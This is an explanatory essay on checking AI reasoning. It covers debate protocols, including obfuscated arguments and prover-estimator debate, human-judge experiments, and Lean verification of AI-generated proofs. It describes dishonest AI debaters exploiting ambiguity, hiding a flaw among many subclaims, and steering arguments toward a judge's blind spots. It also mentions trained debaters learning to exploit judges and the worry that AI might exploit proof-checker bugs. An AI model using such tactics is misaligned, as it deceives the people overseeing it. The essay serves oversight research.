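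*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An AI writes a large change to a program, and its opponent says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces what the function does with that input. The opponent picks out the line where the function calls a library and says the library doesn't behave as described. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version is different. A person can now settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

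If the subclaims together imply the original claim and that claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false. An opponent who picks a false subclaim every time will end at a false statement small enough for the judge to recognise as false. If the claim is true and the defender has split it honestly, the opponent will find no false subclaim to pick.

Dishonest debaters can get around this. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, mostly about physics problems, and on the rules they had added to stop tricks. One trick was to exploit ambiguity. Step 3 of the tablet argument, "the patient takes 100 mg a day", might mean 100 mg from these tablets or 100 mg in total, and a debater can use whichever meaning suits the challenge. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the AI when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can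 later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose its answer to fit.

Another trick was to make only true claims that together gave a misleading impression, so the opponent could find no false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano therefore also let debaters challenge whether the subclaims support the answer. Under this rule, an opponent who knew about the patient's second medicine could object that the argument assumes, without stating it, that the patient gets the drug from no other source.

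### The 2018 result

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can get the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. A polynomial amount of work grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of *memory*, even if the time needed doubles with every added symbol.

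Many board games suggest why this works. To prove that White can force a win, one has to show that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on to the end of the game. Writing out all the possibilities could take longer than the age of the universe, but if two perfect players play the game once, anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the small question at the end correctly, and a pharmacist who approves 30% of wrong steps doesn't meet that condition.

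### How good the judge has to be

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies whatever ability the judge has. A debater can help a biased judge who is willing to reconsider by pointing out the bias, and can help a judge who is able to check facts but doesn't know where to look by showing them where. But if a judge accepts whatever fits their prejudices, both debaters will learn to appeal to those prejudices. On this view, debate improves judgements only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and otherwise makes them worse.

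They call this only an intuition. The threshold might be a wide region where debate does a bit of both, or it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many. The pharmacist could easily be above it for arithmetic but below it for dose limits.

Two informal trials suggest that the outcome of a debate depends on its rules as well as its judge. In one, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions. Irving and Askell consider this weak evidence, because there are easy ways to expose a human liar, such as asking both sides to name many details quickly. In the other trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and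 the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert hadn't noticed. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

### A hundred subclaims and one flaw

Suppose an AI claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. In fact it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody is known to have found them. The AI divides the range where the smaller factor would have to be into a hundred intervals and, for each interval, makes the subclaim that it contains no factor.

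Exactly one of these subclaims is false. The opponent knows this, but identifying the false one would mean narrowing down the factor, and doing so repeatedly would reveal it. The AI doesn't know where the flaw is either. The opponent can only guess, and 99 times out of 100 it will challenge a true subclaim and lose. If the AI splits the challenged interval into another hundred, the chance of reaching the flaw falls to one in 10,000.

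Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and use a similar example, though they doubt it would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that the proof behind the test is comparatively easy to check. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they seemed able to construct such arguments for every problem they studied, and the arguments didn't look suspicious to the judges. The dishonest debater looked for a subclaim that would help support their answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. They then argued for that subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, they were either defending something true or could assume many useful falsehoods.

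In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim F with two assertions, exactly one of which is false. They take any claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". An "if" statement in formal logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The debater can then defend each assertion X with two more, by taking a new claim B, again as likely to be true as false, and asserting both "if B, then X" and "if 'if B, then X' is true, then X is true". Both are true when X is true, and exactly one is false when X is false. Nobody needs to know whether A or B is true. The second round therefore leaves four assertions and the seventh leaves 128, only one of them false.

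The honest opponent's best reply to a hundred such subclaims is that one of them must be false and each has a 1% chance of being the one. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a true argument with a hundred subclaims. If the judge checks one subclaim at random, it will always be true in the true argument, and it will be true 99 times out of 100 in the obfuscated one. Checking fifty would reveal the flaw only half the time, and a judge who can check nearly all hundred has little need for a debate.

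Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to make the conclusion false. One reader suggested that the honest side could instead start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and that this experience is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can follow.

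The 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. The honest side then needs only a polynomial amount of computation. In the software example, the debaters would have to document in full how and why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that such a document can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

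### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol changes the opponent's task. The AI that makes the claim is now called the prover, and its opponent is called the estimator.

| | Recursive debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the claim | the AI defending it | the prover |
| What the opponent does | picks a subclaim to challenge | assigns probabilities to the subclaims |
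| Who picks the subclaim to pursue | the opponent | the prover |
| Who wins if neither side can find the flaw | the AI defending the claim | the estimator |

When the prover picks a subclaim, it has to say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges the subclaim. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses that amount otherwise.

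The estimator can tell that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so it gives that claim a probability of zero. It gives each of the hundred subclaims a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with the zero because it also states that exactly one subclaim is false. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Over a hundred such debates, it can expect to gain 0.01 in 99 of them and lose 0.99 in the other, for a total of zero. So the estimator can keep the prover from profiting from a flaw that neither side can locate just by being honest about its uncertainty.

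When there are several rounds, the prover can also earn a reward by pointing out a mismatch between the estimator's probability for a claim and its probabilities for that claim's subclaims. This prevents the estimator from rejecting a claim in one round and accepting all its subclaims in the next.

The main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover that knows the answers to its subclaims can win against any estimator, however powerful, if the split is stable. *Soundness*, which here is a property of the debate's rules and not of an argument, means that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.

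*Stability* limits how quickly doubts about the subclaims can add up. A split is ρ-stable if the answer derived from the subclaims has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all of its hundred subclaims, ρ is 100, which gives the Suppes–Adams sum. Redundancy among the subclaims lowers ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With 600 studies, 400 support the drug, and at least 100 of those would have to be flawed for the majority to disappear. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of being flawed, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. Adams and Levine's weights, which depend on how essential each premise is, give the same limit.

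The protocol rejects some correct arguments because they aren't stable enough. Suppose a true conclusion depends on a hundred subclaims, and the honest prover knows that all of them are true. A dishonest estimator says that the conclusion is false, that one of the subclaims must be false, and that each is 99% likely to be true. The prover gains only 0.01 whichever subclaim it picks. The obfuscating prover gained the same 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100, so the results barely distinguish the two. The protocol "errs on the side of safety" and rejects both.

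Long mathematical proofs tend to be unstable, because one bad lemma can invalidate the whole proof. Evidence from many independent studies or tests is more stable. But an honest prover needs only one stable argument for its answer. In the software example, it could supply enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if the estimator is uncertain about each one. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a true answer but doesn't help a dishonest prover.

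Stability also determines how much training the AI systems need. If each claim splits into five subclaims, and this continues for six levels, the bottom level has 15,625 statements, and random choices would find a single flaw once in 15,625 debates. If ρ is 2, training would get a useful signal after about 64 debates (the theory leaves out a constant factor). But the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in one split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 91-digit number for a hundred, so the example above illustrates the scoring but would be impractical as a single round of an actual debate.

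Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* in June of that year. The July 2026 revision reports that the paper's last three authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The corrected definition of stability uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone, rather than its probability given the answers to others.

The corrected theorem shows that the prover will answer nearly all the questions correctly if training reaches a suitable equilibrium and nearly all the questions have stable arguments with answerable subclaims. It doesn't guarantee that any single verdict is correct. To rely on a verdict about one patient, the doctor would also need to know that the training had worked and that this patient's case resembled the cases in training.

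### When the judge's errors aren't random

The theorem also assumes that the person's answers in the last round are correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists good human input among the things debate still needs. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to allow for some mistakes when nobody knows where they are.

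Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Before the debate, the opponent chooses a rule that marks at most that fraction of questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent may replace the judge's answer with any answer. An argument that still wins doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular set of questions of that size, so the judge's actual errors wouldn't make it lose, wherever they are.

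A rule that classifies every possible question is too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the opponent at the start and asking the copy whether each question that comes up is marked. To check that the copy doesn't mark too many questions, one can ask it about a random sample. Irving reaches his conclusion about which arguments win by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, and he is unsure how much of it holds for real debaters.

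The pharmacist's measured error rate depends heavily on which population of questions the sample comes from. Suppose the pharmacist answers 10,000 ordinary questions about doses and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%, but 90 of those errors are among only 120 questions about patients with kidney disease. An AI trained to win debates will learn to rest its false arguments on dose limits for these patients, much as an AI trained for approval learns to make the errors its evaluators miss. If every debate ended with a question of that kind, the pharmacist would be wrong 75% of the time. Irving notes that the questions debaters choose are easy to record by watching the debates, but that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to them.

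In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. Irving gave two partial answers. People can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare those with the ordinary judge's answers. To do this, they need to know which population of questions to test. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work they want done, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how much protection they can have while debate remains useful, but that might be much less than the judge's error rate requires.

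Dai's other objection was about debates on narrow questions, such as whether one particular computer program will ever stop running. Even if the judge can answer such questions about any program, only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on this one, so the opponent can mark them all. The defender then loses even if it is right, unless it can prove its answer without the judge. Questions about one patient's kidneys are likewise a tiny fraction of all questions about doses. Irving's reply didn't address this objection.

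The objection looks serious. Measuring ε against only the questions that bear on this patient would prevent the opponent from marking them all, but then the pharmacist's 1% error rate on ordinary questions would be no guide. Someone would have to measure the error rate on kidney patients. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, wanted a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when tired or rushed, and those mistakes may be fairly random, but manipulation produces mistakes in a direction the manipulator chose.

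### Debates with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer. Recchia and colleagues explain that experimenters assign the consultant's answer so that it is right half the time. They also describe a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

Early results were encouraging when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy under this condition. Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of setup with AI debaters and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. A hidden text gives the debaters an obvious advantage in knowledge, and quotations from it give the judge something to check. Earlier experiments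 with short debates and no full access to the text had found no benefit.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on factual claims about COVID-19. Some judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical of the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Roughly half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three short turns, and chose again.

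| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Science and technology claims | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In both studies, judges became more accurate after debate, while consultancy left their accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The COVID-19 study found that debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the debate group's 16-point rise suggests. That group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point difference between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have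 given 50% accuracy, so debate mostly moved people from below that level to slightly above it.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. Someone who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, because the experimenters made half the consultants argue for a falsehood. The doctor's AI is supposed to give the right answer, and in the illustrative figures 98% of its steps are correct. Someone who believed everything GPT-4 wrote in Recchia's experiment would have been right 75% of the time. Neither study compared debate with a single AI honestly doing its best, which is the comparison that would be useful to the doctor.

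Carro and colleagues also found that people who said they were more confident after a debate were right more often, which can help in deciding how far to trust a judge. In the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of the judgements reached that level. Combining the judges' votes after the debate gave 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Having the judges discuss the debate in a group first did not improve accuracy.

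AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The human judges started out knowing much less than any of these models and still improved, so the threshold for judges, if there is one, doesn't depend only on prior knowledge. It may instead depend on how well they can tell a good argument from a bad one, which is harder to measure.

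None of these debaters had practised against their judges. Irving and Askell's hope is about the best possible play, and they warn that honesty could win in an experiment with unpractised debaters only because nobody had yet learned to lie well. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that trained AI debaters. In one, the training made a weak AI judge more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Both experiments seem to have used AI judges, so a pharmacist's accuracy after reading a debate between trained opponents could still be well above or well below 57.6%.

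## Checks that do not depend on approving each step

All the methods so far, including debate, end with somebody judging a step. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way grocers pile oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales wanted more certainty, so in 2003 he began a project to have a computer check the proof, and he finished it in 2014.

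The doctor can also avoid relying on the pharmacist's ticks by testing the conclusion directly or by having someone derive it again in a different way. People still have to take something on trust with each of these checks.

### What a proof checker checks

In a formal proof, the writer states everything in a language precise enough for a program to check every inference. Most of the recent AI results use a language called Lean. The writer gives Lean definitions, a statement that uses them, and a proof. As Xataka explains, a large program called the elaborator translates all this, including any shortcuts, into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation step by step. Lean then accepts the proof or reports an error, and can list the axioms the proof relied on. The kernel rejects bad inferences even if they come from a mistake in the AI's writing or in the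 elaborator, but such a mistake can still change what the statement means.

With a checker like this, doubt no longer grows with the length of the argument. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The function is closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to check. Alpöge also outlined the argument, but an expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said, "It reads like it was written by an insane person", and took it seriously only because of the Lean code.

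If people had approved the steps one by one, adding up their doubts about each step would not have guaranteed anything about the conclusion. With Lean, people have to judge what the final statement says and whether the checker works. They don't need to understand the lemmas in between, because the worst a badly chosen lemma can do is fail to help prove the final statement.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published nine days earlier:

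| Question | What people did | What they still have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | They used the version already in Mathlib | the judgement of the experts who vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | that their computers worked |
| Does it prove that statement? | They compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, using two independent tools | the comparison tools |
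| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | They ran several checkers on the exported proof | the checkers and the logic behind them |

The last question became more pressing during the year. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one try this unless asked to.

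Running several checkers on a Lean proof helps because they are unlikely to have the same bug. Programmers wrote them separately and in different languages. But if Lean's logic were itself flawed, every checker that implemented it correctly would share the flaw. Breitner therefore built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes set theory, which most of mathematics already relies on.

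If Mathlib had defined the hypothesis wrongly (the first row of the table), even perfect checkers would have verified a proof of something else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* overlooks this possibility when it concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose an AI formalises the dose question and includes both the handbook's limit and the limit for kidney patients among its assumptions:

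```
theorem dose_is_safe (limit : Nat)
    (handbook : limit = 150) (kidneys : limit = 80) :
    1000 ≤ limit := by omega
```

The theorem's conclusion is that 1,000 mg is within the limit, and Lean accepts it. (`omega` is a command for routine arithmetic.) The same result takes two steps by hand. If the limit is 150, then "the limit is 150 or 1,000 mg is safe" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the limit is 80, so the first part is false, which leaves "1,000 mg is safe". The same two steps would prove any other claim.

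Lean has correctly verified that if a patient's limit is both 150 and 80, 1,000 mg is within it, but no such patient can exist. The list of axioms wouldn't reveal the problem, because these assumptions are part of the theorem. A reader will spot the contradiction in three lines but might miss it among three hundred assumptions. One precaution is to require the AI to give an example that meets all the assumptions, which it couldn't do here.

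A formal proof rules out bad inferences but not false premises. If the AI deletes the kidney assumption, Lean will still prove that 100 mg is within a limit of 150 mg, and the patient will get too much. This is a small drawback in pure mathematics, where a theorem often assumes nothing beyond the axioms, but it matters much more to the doctor, whose problem was a premise, the 150 mg limit.

A definition can also differ from what the reader expects. Suppose the AI expresses "the dose is within the limit" as "the limit minus the dose is not negative". The kidney patient's limit is 80 and the dose is 100, so the difference is −20 and the statement should be false. But subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 80 − 100 is 0 and Lean will accept the statement. A pharmacist wouldn't know this convention, though experienced Lean users do.

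Ansari and Liza found that mistranslation isn't rare even in material as simple as logic puzzles. Research mathematics uses many more definitions, so its error rate could be quite different. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the flow of fluids. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the Lean proof is logically impeccable. It also reports that mathematicians dispute whether the proof answers the original question, and a proof checker can't settle that dispute.

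People can test a formal translation by deriving familiar consequences from it. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT did this with Alpöge's theorem by checking whether he could use it to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. If the formal statement were subtly wrong, such a derivation would probably fail.

### The 722 manuscripts

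The ten mathematical results OpenAI published in August 2026 each came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The 722 manuscripts it published in October were less thoroughly checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

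Besides withdrawing three manuscripts, OpenAI revised 14 others within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of news summaries, lists repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses among the changes. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg says OpenAI found it in an internal audit.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found only seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, out of roughly 4,000 it attempted. Anyone estimating how many of the unchecked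 proofs are wrong would need that information.

Mathematicians have made the most progress with the "quasi-Riemann" results. One manuscript claims the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and another proves the weaker bound of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says human experts have unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* reports that the mathematician Alexander Dunn said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

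The unchecked share may shrink quickly, because AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante that Buzzard had planned to spend five years on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that an AI then did it in 11 days. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a company's AI agents translated a 7,654-page mathematical reference work into about 16 million lines of Lean. At that rate, OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof would take about 2.4 million lines, a seventh as long as Alpöge's.

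### Testing the conclusion

Sometimes a test makes the reasoning irrelevant. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. A computer search in 1966 found this:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Euler conjectured that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. A computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so Euler was wrong, and anyone can confirm this without knowing how the search worked. Similarly, someone who claims to have factored RSA-2048 only has to show two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. These tests are conclusive because no false answer can pass them.

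Testing a finite number of cases does not by itself prove a claim about infinitely many. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41 × 41. Someone who concluded from the first forty values that the formula always gives a prime would be wrong.

A passed test is stronger evidence for a conclusion if a false conclusion would rarely pass it. The wrong program that fooled its evaluator in the experiment by Wen's group passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, so it would have passed three tests chosen at random only about 2% of the time. Evaluators tend to write easier tests, though. Even random tests often miss rare faults. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests will miss the fault 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

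The doctor could measure the drug in the patient's blood. That would help detect the kidney disease even if nobody had diagnosed it, and the second medicine even if nobody had asked about it. Suppose a twenty-step argument leaves a 12.8% chance that the dose is unsafe, and that a blood test after two weeks flags 90% of unsafe doses and 5% of safe ones. A normal result would lower the chance to 1.5%. On the first day, before the drug has built up, the test might flag only 10% of unsafe doses, so a normal result would lower the chance only to 12.2%.

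Even with the later test, the doctor has to trust that the laboratory tested the right sample and that the blood level predicts harm. The patient also has to take the drug for two weeks first, which is acceptable only if any harm in that time would be mild and reversible.

Scientists test conclusions by comparing predictions with observations. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within one degree of that position. He would almost certainly not have found a planet there if the prediction had been wrong, so the observation was excellent evidence that the planet existed. It was weaker evidence for Le Verrier's reasoning, which had put the planet much too far from the sun. Le Verrier later used the same kind of reasoning to propose another unknown planet, Vulcan,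 to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist.

### Deriving the conclusion again

A second derivation is most useful when an error in the first wouldn't affect it. The three OpenAI manuscripts withdrawn because of a single sign error show the opposite case. One can judge whether two derivations are independent by listing the premises, data, methods and software each relies on and looking for overlap. It also matters who did the work, because two runs of the same AI model may repeat a mistake learned in training, and someone who already knows the expected answer may keep revising their work until they reach it.

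A second pharmacist who looks up the limit in the same handbook adds very little evidence that it is correct. A kidney specialist provides a largely independent check by estimating from a blood sample how fast this patient clears the drug and calculating a dose from that. The handbook and the specialist may still rely on the same source, such as the study that established which blood levels are harmful.

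Agreement on a precise answer is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or no. Suppose two independent derivations are each wrong 10% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong derivations always agree, so matching answers have a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If a wrong derivation is equally likely to give any of a hundred incorrect numbers, that chance falls to about 0.01%. The specialist should therefore calculate a limit in milligrams before seeing the pharmacist's, rather than say whether 150 mg sounds right.

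Alpöge's theorem also confirms the conclusions of OpenAI's quasi-Riemann manuscripts, because if all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8 or 11/12. According to HeadTopics, his work began in earnest on 6 October, the day OpenAI published, so he might have borrowed ideas from the manuscripts. But his code depends on nothing outside Mathlib, so no error in them could have entered his proof unnoticed. The manuscripts' own arguments might still contain errors, so a mathematician who wants to reuse their methods has to check them.

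### One system that people could always trust

It would be convenient to have a single AI that people could trust to verify anything. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system can't also match people on every problem. They use strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
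- A group of people *trust* the system if they all assume that it is accurate, rightly or wrongly.
- A system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose system A examines programs and outputs whether they always stop. Somebody writes a program G that first runs A on G itself. If A outputs "G always stops", G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once.

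If A said that G always stops, G would run forever and A would have made a false claim. So an accurate A never says it, which means that G does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops, but A can't say so without making it false. A is therefore not human-level. (This version assumes that A always gives an answer and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without those assumptions.)

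The person doesn't have to be smarter than A. Their proof assumes that A is accurate, and if A isn't, G might run forever. The person also has the advantage that G doesn't react to what *they* say. You could play the same trick on the pharmacist by asking, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. A bystander who knew that the pharmacist never says anything false could safely predict that the pharmacist won't answer no.

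Allowing some error doesn't remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that estimates probabilities and only has to be within 25 percentage points of the truth whenever it answers. If that system always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops with at least 99% probability, but the system will always answer "don't know" about it.

The theorem shows that every accurate, trusted system fails on *some* problem, but not that all systems fail on the same one. A different system could confirm that G stops, although there would be another program on which that system fails. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular conclusion is impossible to check. Its proof even verifies that G stops if A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of problems. Lean's kernel only checks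 the proofs it receives, rather than trying to decide every question, so the theorem didn't prevent it from checking Alpöge's. The safety of the patient's dose doesn't depend on what the AI says about it, so the doctor's question doesn't have the circularity used in the theorem's proof.

### Rare events and values

The doctor's question is fairly easy to test. Suppose instead that one AI puts the chance of a serious accident at a new reactor within ten years at 1%, and another puts it at 10%. Ten years without an accident would favour the first AI by only 1.1 to 1, since it gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the second gave it 90%. An accident would favour the second by 10 to 1, but by then it would be too late to use the forecast.

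Checking a conclusion against more cases helps if the cases are similar enough. To show with 95% confidence that a drug kills fewer than one patient in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients without a death, but there aren't 30,000 reactors of a new design to study in the same way. The proof checker Lean could verify that a 1% risk follows from the assumed failure rates of pumps and valves, but not that those rates are right. A second team of forecasters would probably study the same few past accidents as the first.

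Value judgements are harder to check in these ways. A proof that 100 mg is acceptable for a patient in pain needs a premise about how much risk is acceptable, and Lean accepts whatever premise the writer supplies. The blood test measures only the drug, so it can't show whether the pain relief is worth the risk. A second doctor may agree only because both doctors are cautious. The closest thing to a test is to let the patient try a lower dose for a few weeks and then ask whether they would accept the risk of the higher one.
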